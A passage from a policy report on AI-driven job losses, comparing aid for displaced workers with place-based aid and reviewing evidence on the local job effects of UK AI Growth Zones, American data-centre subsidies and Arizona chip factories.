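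California limits that risk by requiring most firms to first reach a score that officials can't adjust, and by keeping a public record of each award, which makes favours easier to spot. The payment rules also limit the cost of a bad choice, because a favoured firm that never hires anyone gets nothing. But they don't prevent windfalls, because a company that already plans to hire 50 people can promise to hire 50, or 40 to be safe, and then collect the full credit.

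## Where AI job losses fall and whether aid should follow places

An economic zone is a good way to help laid-off workers only where many of them live close together. If AI removes jobs a few at a time across a whole country, any zone will leave out most of the people who need help. The choice between helping places and helping individual workers therefore depends on where AI job losses occur. There is much better data on where they could occur than on where they have.

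### Exposure is highest in office-heavy cities

AI exposure measures how many of a job's tasks AI could do. Researchers map it by scoring each occupation and averaging the scores over the jobs in each county or city. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, based their scores on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They gave a task twice as much weight when Claude did it with little human input as when a person worked through it with Claude. The most exposed counties include Manhattan, San Francisco, Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley and the county around Seattle, where many people work in programming, marketing and other office jobs. Earlier automation mostly disrupted the work of less-educated, lower-paid people, according to a separate analysis from Brookings, the think tank that also published the 2026 paper.

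The differences between places are modest, though. States with large office cities, such as Massachusetts and New York, score between 13% and 17%, while Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota score 10% or 11%. By Washington State's own measure, 25% of the state's jobs are in exposed occupations, compared with 30% in Seattle and King County, according to Focal News' *State report* (2026). If AI eliminated a tenth of the exposed jobs everywhere in the state, Seattle-King County would lose 3% of its jobs and the state as a whole would lose 2.5%, a difference that is a weak reason to draw a zone around Seattle.

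The range is much wider between countries. In a chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues estimate that about 16% of workers are highly exposed in some regions and more than 70% in others. They count an occupation as highly exposed if ChatGPT 3.5, released in 2022, could help with more than half of its tasks. Newer models can do far more, so the figures probably understate exposure and may rank the regions wrongly.

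Some forecasts suggest that American losses will be more concentrated. In an index reported by Fortune (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are vulnerable to AI. He expects 14 "knowledge-driven" metropolitan areas, including San Jose, Boston and Raleigh-Durham, to suffer 3.6 times the job losses of places that depend on traditional manufacturing. He projects these losses from what AI could do, and remote work may make them less concentrated. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) models five American metropolitan areas and accounts for residents who work remotely for firms elsewhere. This adjustment lowers the projected exposure of financial jobs in the San Francisco area by about 17% in 2027, because some people there work for firms in cities that adopt AI more slowly. Likewise, a San Francisco firm that adopts AI early could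 lay off people who live hundreds of miles away.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, expects places with low exposure to AI to be safer in the near term but to miss some of the productivity gains.

### What records of actual layoffs show

A high exposure score does not mean that a job will disappear. An accountant whose software does half the bookkeeping might lose her job, or might take on twice as many clients. Researchers need layoff records to find out which is happening, and California has some of the most detailed. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) gave each person who claimed unemployment insurance an exposure score based on their last occupation.

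They found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2026. These occupations' share of all claims rose from 27.8% in 2017–2019 to 30.3% in 2023–2025, but the rise was not statistically significant. The October 2026 update to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows that their claims have since fallen slightly, to about 49,800 a month.

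In the San Francisco Bay Area, by contrast, unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Across California, claims from exposed workers with a bachelor's degree rose from about 13,000 a month to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. An exposure map would predict both increases, but technology companies were also laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic, and interest rates were high. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started the trend. Hyman and colleagues think such explanations fit 2023 better than 2025 and 2026, but they do not conclude that AI caused the increases. Hyman calls the findings "an early signal" in Route Fifty's *California has started to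 track AI-related job loss* (2026), and says they do not point to any particular policy.

The method can detect AI layoffs when they happen. Hyman and colleagues studied six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the affected staff claimed within ten weeks.

However, claims data miss people who were never laid off. Self-employed people usually can't claim, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites several studies that found falling demand or pay for freelance writing and translation. Young people who never get a first job can't claim either. Barreto and colleagues cite research finding that early-career employment fell in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while total employment kept growing. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's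 effect may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. In November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Those figures are consistent with Irwin and Brown's suggestion, though one month of data is little evidence.

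Unemployment in the United States has not tracked local exposure to AI. *Unemployment Woes Spreading Across Urban and Rural America* (Chinni, 2026) reports that it rose in 12 of 15 types of county between January 2025 and January 2026. A separate analysis by the American Communities Project, which created the county types, found no obvious pattern in where it had risen. The increases were in well-educated suburbs, which are likely to have many exposed jobs, but also in the rural South and Native American areas. The New York City Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?* describes a pickup in hiring alongside a weak market for new graduates in the city, which is one of the most exposed places. AI may not explain that weakness, since the New York Federal Reserve attributes much of the rise in new graduates' unemployment to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for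 College-Grad Unemployment*.

So far, job losses have matched AI exposure in the Bay Area and among graduates in California, but not across the state or the country. Most national studies comparing occupations also find no clear fall in employment in the exposed ones. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026) shows that these results are too imprecise to rule out substantial losses. Comparing regions is even harder. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on predicted exposure instead of actual AI use, and its regional data cannot track people who commute or move.

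Barreto and colleagues measured each region's exposure to earlier digital technology by the number of patents relevant to its industries. Between 2012 and 2017, highly exposed regions in Europe and the United States gained extra jobs equal to about 0.4% of their working-age population, although regions where the technology mainly suited routine manual work lost jobs. A government that had sent aid to the most exposed regions in 2012 would mostly have helped places that went on to grow.

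### How factory towns recovered without their workers

Losses that did concentrate in places followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who have studied this "China shock" for more than a decade, estimate that it cost as many as two million American jobs. They measure how much new competition each area faced:

exposure of an area = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × growth in competing imports)

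A town where a third of workers made furniture therefore had a high score, and a town that relied on a hospital had a low one. In 2025 the three economists and two co-authors published research that follows individual workers as well as areas. Barreto and colleagues applied the same method to Canada and Europe. The table compares a highly exposed area, at around the 80th to 90th percentile, with an average one. The changes are percentages of the initial working-age population, up to 2018:

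| | Manufacturing jobs | Other jobs | All jobs | When other jobs made up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 | 2013 |
| Nine Western European countries | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 | 2015 |
| Germany | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 | From the start |
| Canada | −0.4 | No offsetting gain | Still lower | Not by the end of the study |

The American areas ended up with more jobs than less exposed areas, but the new jobs mostly went to other people. Moves into other local industries account for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing employment, and moves to other regions for 15%. About 65% came from ageing, as older workers passed 64 and fewer young people took factory jobs. The ageing share can include more than orderly retirement. It would also count a machinist who lost her job at 52 in 2005 and never worked again, because she was over 64 by 2019.

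The original factory workers had lower earnings for years, and the lowest paid lost the most because they were least likely to leave manufacturing. Government benefits replaced only a small share of the lost income. The number of jobs in these areas had fully recovered by 2018, but the original factory workers had not adapted.

AI could affect places differently from import competition, because it changes occupations, while imports hit particular industries. A town could limit its risk from imports by having several industries. But a bank, a hospital and a city council all employ people in payroll and customer service, and all three might cut those jobs in the same year. However, cities with many graduates recovered faster from factory closures, and places with universities, varied services and younger populations coped better with industrial decline. The cities most exposed to AI have many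 of these advantages. Nobody knows whether a large supply of graduates will help a city as much when AI can do a lot of graduate work.

### How layoffs spread through a town

A large layoff also hurts people who never worked for the employer. California's unemployment insurance pays up to half of previous earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. If an insurer in a California town with 20,000 jobs laid off 1,000 people who earned $60,000 a year, benefits would replace about 39% of their pay. Someone who earned $120,000 would get less than 20%. Better-paid office workers therefore lose a larger share of their income than most factory workers would.

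If 1,000 households each cut their local spending by $12,000 a year, shops and restaurants lose $12 million in annual sales. If those businesses employ one person for every $60,000 of sales, another 200 people lose their jobs, and they spend less in turn.

The local government loses money too. Suppose the insurer's half-empty building falls in value from $50 million to $20 million. At a property tax rate of 2%, the town loses $600,000 a year, enough to pay about eight teachers. The town has to make cuts just as more residents need help, and worse services give people another reason to leave. Leo Feler and Mine Senses found in 2017 that house prices and business activity fell in American areas competing with Chinese imports, which reduced tax revenue and the services it paid for.

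The OECD's *Place‑based policies for displaced workers* adds that the decline of a major employer can spread job losses through its suppliers. But the size of the local economy matters a great deal. The insurer and the shops together cut 1,200 jobs, which is 6% of the jobs in this town but would be about 0.1% in a city region with a million jobs.

### Aid that follows the worker

The strongest argument for helping workers directly is that the aid goes to the people who lost their jobs, even if their next job is somewhere else. The best-studied example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave training and income support to Americans who lost their jobs to imports.

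An official evaluation in 2012 found that the programme left society $53,802 worse off per participant. Participants earned little while training and had only just caught up with other unemployed workers after four years. But the study covered the Great Recession, and four years may have been too short to capture the benefits. Participants may also have had worse prospects from the start.

In 2018 Benjamin Hyman got around the last problem by using differences between government investigators. Some approved many more applications than others from similar workplaces, so a worker's chance of getting help depended partly on who handled the case. He compared the later earnings of workers with lenient and strict investigators, then scaled up the difference because many workers would have had the same result with either, as in the California Competes calculation. He estimated that workers earned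 about $50,000 more over ten years after retraining, although they gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training. They were also more likely to change industry and move to areas with better opportunities. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short. This study is more convincing than the 2012 evaluation, but it measures the benefit for workers whose approval depended on the investigator, and the benefit may differ in clear-cut cases.

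Wage insurance is simpler. It pays people who accept a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. The American version covered workers aged 50 and over and paid half the difference, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $60,000 to $48,000 would receive $6,000 a year until the $10,000 ran out after 20 months. Hyman and two co-authors compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that wage insurance raised the probability of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, after which the effect faded. It also raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years and more than paid for itself through extra tax and lower benefit spending. But it covered only people whose new job paid no more than about $50,000 a year, so an office worker who went from $120,000 to $90,000 would have received nothing.

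Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes a new kind of insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The plan has no results yet to compare with those of wage insurance.

Trade Adjustment Assistance reached too few workers for its good results among participants to be of much use. Leibenluft reports that it covered an average of only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and that fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Officials approved no applications in the programme's first six years. Later applicants often waited months or years because they had to show that imports had caused their job losses. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

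Proving that AI caused a layoff could be harder still. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. Leibenluft therefore wants most support to be open to everyone who loses a job, with extra help for groups that AI hits especially hard. He also objects to giving a well-paid worker replaced by AI more help than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason. Equitable Growth, the think tank that published his paper, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about the scale of AI job losses does not justify delay. Governments can provide general support without first settling how many losses AI has caused.

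### The case for helping places

Aid to workers does less good where there are no jobs for them to take. In most OECD countries, fewer than 3% of people move between regions each year, and older and less-skilled workers are especially likely to stay. Family, housing costs and childcare keep people where they are. To make moving easier, Austria pays up to €400 a month towards a second home for unemployed people who take a job in another region. But Barreto and colleagues think such payments will have little effect unless housing and childcare are also available. When few people leave, wages and employment in the area can stay low for a decade or more.

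Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers argued in *Jobs for the Heartland* (2018) that governments should subsidise work more generously where many people are out of work, because a subsidy there is more likely to employ someone who would otherwise have no job. Timothy Bartik similarly argues that new jobs raise employment rates more in distressed areas than in booming ones, where newcomers fill more of the vacancies. Both arguments hold only if the subsidy creates jobs, which most state enterprise zones failed to do.

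Cecile Gaubert and three other economists make a different case in *Place-Based Redistribution*. A benefit that shrinks by, say, 30 cents for every extra dollar a person earns goes only to people on low incomes, but it discourages them from earning more. A payment to everyone in a poor area does not shrink as earnings rise, but some of the money goes to better-off residents, and other people may move in to collect it. It works best where most residents are poor and few outsiders would move for the money.

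These arguments support aid to places with few jobs or low incomes, whether or not AI is the cause, but not aid to the places with the highest AI exposure. Some of the most exposed places, such as Manhattan and Santa Clara County, have high incomes, so a payment to everyone there would go largely to people who do not need it. An exposed city would qualify only if its employment fell a long way, and that fall would justify aid whatever the city's exposure score.

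Past American aid for places hit by trade does little to settle whether aid should follow places, because there was so little of it. One programme for areas that lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada received less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out. Congress created a larger one in 2009 and repealed it by 2012. The OECD's study of aid for laid-off workers draws on eight international case studies, which can show how programmes worked but not what would have happened without them. Barreto and colleagues describe Australian programmes that combined training, job placement and mental health support in declining areas. They also cite research suggesting that training and help with job searches softened the China shock's effect on local employment.

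### Which kind of aid fits which losses

A town that depends on one employer has the best claim to local aid. Suppose that employer is an insurer, and the nearest city is two hours away. If the insurer closes, paying only its former staff would leave the café owner without customers and the town without tax revenue. Temporary money for public services and help with reusing the building would support both. The workers would still need their own aid, because the town could recover as American factory areas did, with the new jobs going to other people. In the 1960s, managers, unions and outside experts jointly ran a fund at the meatpacking company Armour that helped workers replaced by automation retrain or relocate. They improved the programme after learning from early failures. The case for local aid would be much weaker if the insurer were in a suburb with thousands of other employers nearby.

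A city with many similar offices is harder to judge. Suppose 20 companies each cut 100 claims-processing jobs over two years. No single cut would resemble a factory closure, and some may be too small to trigger the 60 days' notice that American law requires before a mass layoff. But 2,000 people with the same skills would be competing for a shrinking number of similar jobs. They would need to change occupation, and in a large city they could often do so without moving. Training for jobs that local employers are struggling to fill would help more than tax breaks for the whole city, which would mostly go to firms with no connection to the layoffs. Aid for the city itself would make sense if employment also fell among people who had never worked in those offices.

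If AI job losses are spread thinly, most of the people who need help will live outside any zone. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance can reach them anywhere, as long as claimants don't have to prove AI was responsible and wage insurance covers better-paid jobs. But neither would help a graduate who can't find a first job because employers have stopped hiring, since she has no previous wage to insure. If slower hiring is AI's main effect, governments would also need to offer training or subsidised first jobs to people who have never been laid off.

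## AI zones and data centres: local effects so far

The UK government chose its AI Growth Zones for their land and electricity supply, not because AI had displaced workers there. Its first aim is to get large data centres built quickly, and it hopes that jobs and skills for local people will follow. American states compete for the same investment, mostly with tax breaks. The British zones are too new to have measured effects, but economists have begun to estimate how American data centres affected their host counties. Their estimates range from no detectable gain in jobs to a large one.

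### What developers and councils get in a British zone

The UK government describes the wait for a grid connection as the biggest obstacle to its zones. It plans to hold network capacity for them at particular connection points, and to give them priority when other projects drop out of the queue. It is also exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines. It estimates that these measures together could bring power to a site up to five years sooner. To speed up planning decisions, it is setting up a £4.5 million national team to help councils with data-centre applications. Ministers can also take over an application in England if they think it necessary.

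Some developers will also get cheaper electricity from April 2027, if the legislation passes in time. The discount will be worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England. Wind farms in Scotland sometimes generate more electricity than the network can carry elsewhere, and managing this costs money. A data centre near the wind farms can reduce that cost by using some of the surplus. The government intends to pay for the discount from the savings, so that other customers' bills do not rise. But a data centre also draws power on calm days, when there is no surplus, so whether the savings cover the discount will depend on how officials calculate them.

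The discount could be very large. For a 500-megawatt site in Scotland that ran at full power all year:

500 megawatts × 8,760 hours × £24 ≈ £105 million a year

The government puts the saving at up to £80 million a year, which implies that the site would use about three-quarters of its capacity on average. The zone's fund for AI adoption, local research and start-ups is initially up to £5 million. One developer could therefore save 16 times as much each year as the whole zone receives for local firms and residents.

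Councils in England have more to gain from business rates, the tax on commercial property, because they will keep all the growth in this revenue within a zone for 25 years. The government estimates this will be worth £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. The offer covers only two of the five zones, because the others are in Wales and Scotland. Lanarkshire instead has a commitment of £540 million over 15 years for the local community, to pay for training, coding clubs, charities and foodbanks, according to a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026). That is £36 million a year, far more than the government's own adoption fund.

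### Where the promise of 15,000 jobs comes from

By January 2026 the UK government had designated five AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. There are still five under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it expected the zones to create more than 15,000 jobs by the early 2030s, but that it had no comprehensive data on jobs created so far.

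The published figures for individual zones mix several kinds of job:

| Zone | Promised jobs | What the figure includes or where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| South Wales | More than 5,000 | Scaled up from a Northumberland project, with jobs at suppliers added |
| North East | 4,000 for the Northumberland project | The developer |
| North Wales | 3,450 | Construction, temporary and technical jobs |
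| Lanarkshire | 3,400 | About 800 AI and digital jobs, plus construction and infrastructure work |

The two Welsh forecasts come from a government minister's parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026). According to the trade magazine Public Sector Executive, the 800 in Lanarkshire include AI researchers and software engineers as well as the data centre's permanent staff.

Foxglove, a campaign group, found that ministers had taken the Northumberland figure from the county council, which had taken it from QTS, the company that wanted permission to build. QTS may be right about its own staffing plans, but it also has a strong interest in a high number.

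In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT (2025), the department that runs the zones, explained its estimate of 5,000 jobs in South Wales. It started with the 1,200 construction jobs and 400 operational jobs it expected in Northumberland, scaled them up because South Wales would have much more capacity, and multiplied by 1.5 to 1.6 to include jobs at suppliers. Applying only the multiplier to the Northumberland jobs gives about 2,500, so the scaling must have roughly doubled the total. If the mix of jobs is the same as in Northumberland, about three-quarters of the 5,000 are construction jobs or depend on them, and about 1,250 would remain after construction ends.

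Scaling up job figures from smaller data centres may overstate employment, because large data centres need fewer staff per megawatt. DSIT checked its estimate against figures from the trade body techUK, which put operational employment at 20 to 88 people in a typical data centre of 5.7 to 7 megawatts. At those rates, a 500-megawatt site would employ between 1,800 and 6,300 people. The Lanarkshire developers plan up to 500 megawatts and expect about 800 AI and digital jobs.

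National job forecasts are also disputed. IET's *UK data centre boom could create just a quarter of promised jobs* reports that techUK expects data centres to create more than 40,000 jobs by 2035, while the environmental think tank Verdant uses a database of planned sites to estimate 10,400 direct jobs. Adding supplier jobs using DSIT's multiplier would raise Verdant's figure only to about 16,000. *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government and techUK both reject Verdant's method.

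Planning records so far show little sign that the zones are speeding up construction. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports figures that the property data firm Search Acumen obtained from public bodies. South Oxfordshire, which contains the first zone, granted one relevant permission in 2025, compared with five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects were under way before the government designated the North East zone in September 2025. Developers may be preparing applications that do not yet appear in the records, and may be waiting for grid connections before they spend money on planning. South Wales has also secured its first announced customer, the cloud company Nebius. This evidence is not enough to call the zones a failure, but the 15,000 jobs remain a forecast.

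### What American states pay for

Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax on the equipment they buy. A company that fills a building with $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax saves $60 million, and it saves more when it replaces the servers a few years later. The exemption is usually worth most to the companies with the biggest budgets, and its cost rises automatically as they build.

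Virginia's tax exemption for data centres cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026). Opportunity Zones cost the federal government about as much nationwide in an average year between 2020 and 2024. Virginia's true loss is smaller if some of the data centres would otherwise have gone to another state, because Virginia could not have taxed those. A watchdog group cited by the economist Michael Hicks puts Texas's lost revenue at more than $1 billion. Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma are reconsidering their programmes, and more than 100 American communities have put a moratorium on new data centres.

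Data centres can receive very large subsidies per job. CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), a blog post from a British research centre on trade policy, cites American deals worth about $10 billion that received at least $811 million in tax abatements and promised an estimated 837 permanent jobs. If the abatements caused every one of those jobs, the subsidy comes to about $970,000 a job, eight times the average for the large company deals that Slattery and Zidar studied.

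Opportunity Zones could add a federal subsidy for data centres, since their rules suit long-lived buildings. The Treasury has approved 6,576 zones for the second round, 2,594 of them rural (Betz and Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin names new economic Opportunity Zones to spur private investment*). Rural areas often have the land that data centres need. But there is no public list of what Opportunity Zone funds buy, so we cannot tell from official figures how much of the money has gone into data centres.

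### Four estimates of the effect on jobs

Data centre developers look for cheap power, land, fibre-optic cables and a supportive government. Many of the counties they pick were already growing, as were many Opportunity Zones. The four American studies differ mainly in how they account for the way developers choose sites.

Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, whose results appear in the Brookings summary, compared counties that got a data centre with counties where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. Their data cover about 1,500 facilities, 52 cancelled projects and employment from 2003 to 2024. In the decade after a county's first large data centre opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. Because these industries are small, the increases amount to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change.

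The cancelled projects make a good comparison group because developers had judged their sites suitable too. But there are only 52, and a developer might cancel because the local economy had weakened, which would make building look more beneficial than it was. Bahar and Wright have also revised their published estimates for employment, wages and house prices after adding many more facilities, so the estimates may change again.

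In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks, an economist who advises against data-centre incentives, used difference-in-differences to compare Texan counties that gained data centres with those that did not. The only clear gain was in commercial construction, at about 195 jobs for each new data centre. He estimated 153 extra jobs in data processing and hosting, but the confidence interval included zero. Employment across the whole information sector, which also includes telecommunications and publishing, did not rise. He concluded that data centres create no net jobs.

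His evidence supports a narrower conclusion. His estimate of 153 jobs is too noisy to distinguish from zero, but it is equally compatible with the 100 to 200 jobs that Bahar and Wright found. Total employment had also been following a different trend in counties with data centres, so Hicks could not use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on all jobs. He instead compared employment in the quarters before and after each opening and found no significant gain. His suggestion that some of the new jobs are reclassified existing ones is more persuasive. Since 2010, the American telecommunications industry has lost 294,000 jobs and data processing has gained 256,000, and some workers may have kept doing similar work while official statistics moved them from one industry to the other.

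Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found much larger gains. They estimate that when a data centre opens, total employment rises by about 3.5%, wages by 5%, the number of businesses by almost 5% and household income by about 2%, according to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*. The gains come almost entirely from metropolitan counties. Elsewhere they found no measurable increase in jobs or businesses, only a small fall in unemployment. They attribute the difference to cities having the contractors, engineers and suppliers that a data centre needs, while rural counties have to bring them in from outside.

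The remaining study is Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. It covers more than 3,000 counties from 1995 to 2020 and uses what economists call a shift-share design, which predicts each county's data-centre growth from two things that the county's recent economy could not have influenced:

predicted growth in a county = its historical suitability × growth of data centres abroad

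The first version measured suitability by a county's distance to the nearest junction of long-distance fibre cables and by its share of the country's urban graduates in 1980. As data centres boomed in China and elsewhere, the prediction rose most in the counties that were already suitable. Alvarez and colleagues then estimated how employment changed where predicted growth was higher. When a county's total data-centre revenue multiplied by about 2.7 (one unit on their logarithmic scale), its total employment rose by 3.9%.

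| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright | Counties where developers cancelled a project | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county |
| Hicks | Texan counties without a new data centre | 153 in data processing, not distinguishable from zero; about 195 in commercial construction |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after a data centre opens | 3.5% of all jobs; no gain outside metropolitan areas |
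| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties with different predicted growth | 3.9% of all jobs for each unit of growth in data-centre revenue |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The gap is partly because the estimates count different jobs. Bahar and Wright's figure covers the industries closest to data centres, while total employment also includes builders, restaurant workers and everyone else. But this cannot explain the whole gap. In a county with 50,000 jobs, a 3.5% gain is 1,750 jobs. If 150 of those are in the data centre's own industries, each of the 150 would have to bring more than ten others. Even at the top of the range Bartik considers plausible, two jobs in total for each direct one, the gain would be only about 300 jobs. Construction crews and later data centres that follow the first could add to this, but the 3.5% probably also includes growth that would have happened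 without a data centre.

The same doubt applies to the first version of the shift-share study. Counties with many urban graduates in 1980 later prospered for many reasons, including the growth of software and finance, and the estimated effect of data centres could include some of that prosperity. A simpler comparison of having a data centre with having none puts the gain in total employment at about 19%, or 9,500 jobs in a county with 50,000 jobs. Few data centres employ more than a few hundred people, so an effect of that size is not credible. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the 3.9% estimate fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant, though the gain in data processing persisted.

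Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced both of their measures of suitability. The new measures are based on where the terrain made it cheap to lay long-distance cables and where a building could connect to them. These measures do not predict how counties were doing before the data-centre boom, which is an important improvement. Total employment and payroll still rise in the revised paper, so the evidence for some wider gain holds up under a better test.

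The average effect in these studies may not carry over to AI sites, because most of the data centres served cloud computing and ordinary business software, and the new AI campuses are much larger. In Hicks's data, counties that got data centres in the early 2010s gained more jobs than counties that got them later. One would expect fewer jobs per site as companies automate the work, but Hicks also had fewer years of data for the later counties.

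The metropolitan result matters for Britain because developers may want land and power in places with few other businesses. A zone on Anglesey, an island in North Wales, has fewer suppliers nearby than one in Newcastle's suburbs. Early French research that CITP cites also found that the gains in construction and business services were concentrated in cities and went mainly to highly skilled workers.

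Selection also affects AI zones in other countries. China's science ministry began designating AI pilot zones in 2019, starting with Beijing, and looked for cities that already had strong AI research and industry. Those cities would probably have produced more AI patents and more successful technology firms even without the designation, so comparing them with ordinary cities would overstate the policy's effect. Patents and company productivity, the natural outcomes for judging an AI policy, also would not show whether local residents had found better jobs.

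### What county figures leave out

All four studies measure effects in the county that got the data centre, so they count jobs that moved there from the next county as gains. Hicks did not test for effects on neighbouring counties, reasoning that if the host county had none, its neighbours would have none either. That does not follow, because a data centre's suppliers may be based across the county line.

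Little is also known about who takes the jobs, because most of the data record where people work. The exception is the income tax data in the first version of the shift-share study, which record where people live. For each unit of growth in data-centre revenue, total wages reported by residents and the number of tax returns both rose by 5.9%, so average wages per return did not change. Some of the additional taxpayers may have been residents who had found work, but many were probably newcomers. Bahar and Wright's finding that wages did not rise also suggests this, but Yue and Zeng's finding of a 5% increase does not.

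Electricity prices are harder still, because power networks do not stop at county boundaries. Consider a network with fixed costs of $100 million a year that sells one million megawatt-hours. Each megawatt-hour has to carry $100 of those costs. A data centre then doubles sales:

if it needs $50 million a year of new lines and power stations: $150 million ÷ 2 million = $75

if it needs $150 million a year: $250 million ÷ 2 million = $125

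A large new customer can lower or raise everyone's electricity price, depending on how much spare capacity the network has and who pays for any expansion. Studies have found both effects. Yue and Zeng estimate that prices rise by about 5% in the places where they can measure the effect clearly. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compares American states and finds that doubling data-centre capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5%, for a given level of residential demand.

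In the first shift-share study, electricity prices rose slightly more in counties with more data-centre growth, but the difference disappeared when counties were compared within the same state. This is weak evidence that data centres do not affect prices, because neighbouring counties often buy power from the same market. A data centre could raise prices in both, and comparing them would hide the increase. In the revised version, higher prices appear only some years after the data centres arrive.

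Data centres can raise power costs across a wide region. In the market that serves 65 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year, and data centres accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, according to the Brookings summary. Their share is about $8 billion, or $125 a person, although businesses will pay part of it. The state comparison uses prices up to 2024, when networks had more spare capacity, so it may be a poor guide to what happens as AI demand outgrows supply.

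### The chip factories in Arizona

Chip factories are the closest thing to a test of how very large, highly automated investments affect a local economy. Since 2020, the chipmakers TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion to Maricopa County, Arizona, which contains Phoenix, with support from the federal CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026) compares employment there with a weighted average of similar counties elsewhere, separately for 11 industries. It excludes the surrounding Arizona counties so that jobs moving from them to Maricopa would not distort the comparison.

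Employment rose by an average of about 16,800 jobs from the start of construction in 2021 to the end of 2025, and the total gain had reached about 26,500 by 2025. Of the average gain, about 9,700 jobs were in construction and 7,100 in industries that supply chip factories. More than 80% of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services, such as selling and maintaining equipment, because specialised manufacturers move only when a site is big enough to justify a new factory.

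Employment in chip manufacturing itself did not measurably change. TSMC had more than 3,000 workers at its new plant by early 2025, but Intel was cutting staff across the company. Intel would probably have made most of those cuts anyway, so the new plant may still have created manufacturing jobs. The result does show that a company's own hiring figures can be a misleading guide to local employment.

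The federal grants came to about $550,000 for each job that existed in 2025, or nearly $1 million including tax credits. Earlier research on government stimulus spending found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job. The comparison is a little unfair because companies had spent less than a quarter of the promised investment by then, and the cost per job should fall as more factories open. But many of the jobs counted are construction jobs, which will end when the building stops.

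Wu and Liu also found that house prices and consumer prices rose by four to five percentage points more in Maricopa than in the comparison counties. They don't attribute this difference to the factories, because construction began during the recovery from the pandemic, when many people were moving to Arizona. The employment estimates have some of the same uncertainty because they are based on a single county.

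Data centres would probably do worse than chip factories on permanent jobs. According to Dods, the Northumberland campus will cost £10 billion and employ 400 people on site, or £25 million per job. Both kinds of project employ thousands of people during construction. A town that hosts one campus cannot keep those workers busy for many years, as a region that kept starting new projects could.

### Would the data centres have come anyway?

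None of these job figures measures the effect of a subsidy. They measure the effect of a data centre, and the two are the same only if the data centre would not have come without the money. Bahar and Wright found that incentives came to about 2% of construction spending in counties with hyperscale sites, which are the huge campuses that companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own use. They conclude that power, land and fibre decide where these go. Suppose a $1 billion campus receives $20 million and brings 150 jobs:

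cost per job if the subsidy was decisive: $20 million ÷ 150 ≈ $133,000

cost per job if it is decisive for one campus in ten: $133,000 ÷ 0.1 ≈ $1.3 million

Incentives were far larger, at 62% of investment, in counties with colocation sites, whose owners rent out space to other companies. That share seems too high, and the records may miss some of the investment. If subsidies do sway these developers more, governments are paying for the type of data centre that brings the least local benefit, since Bahar and Wright found no growth in telecommunications jobs around colocation sites.

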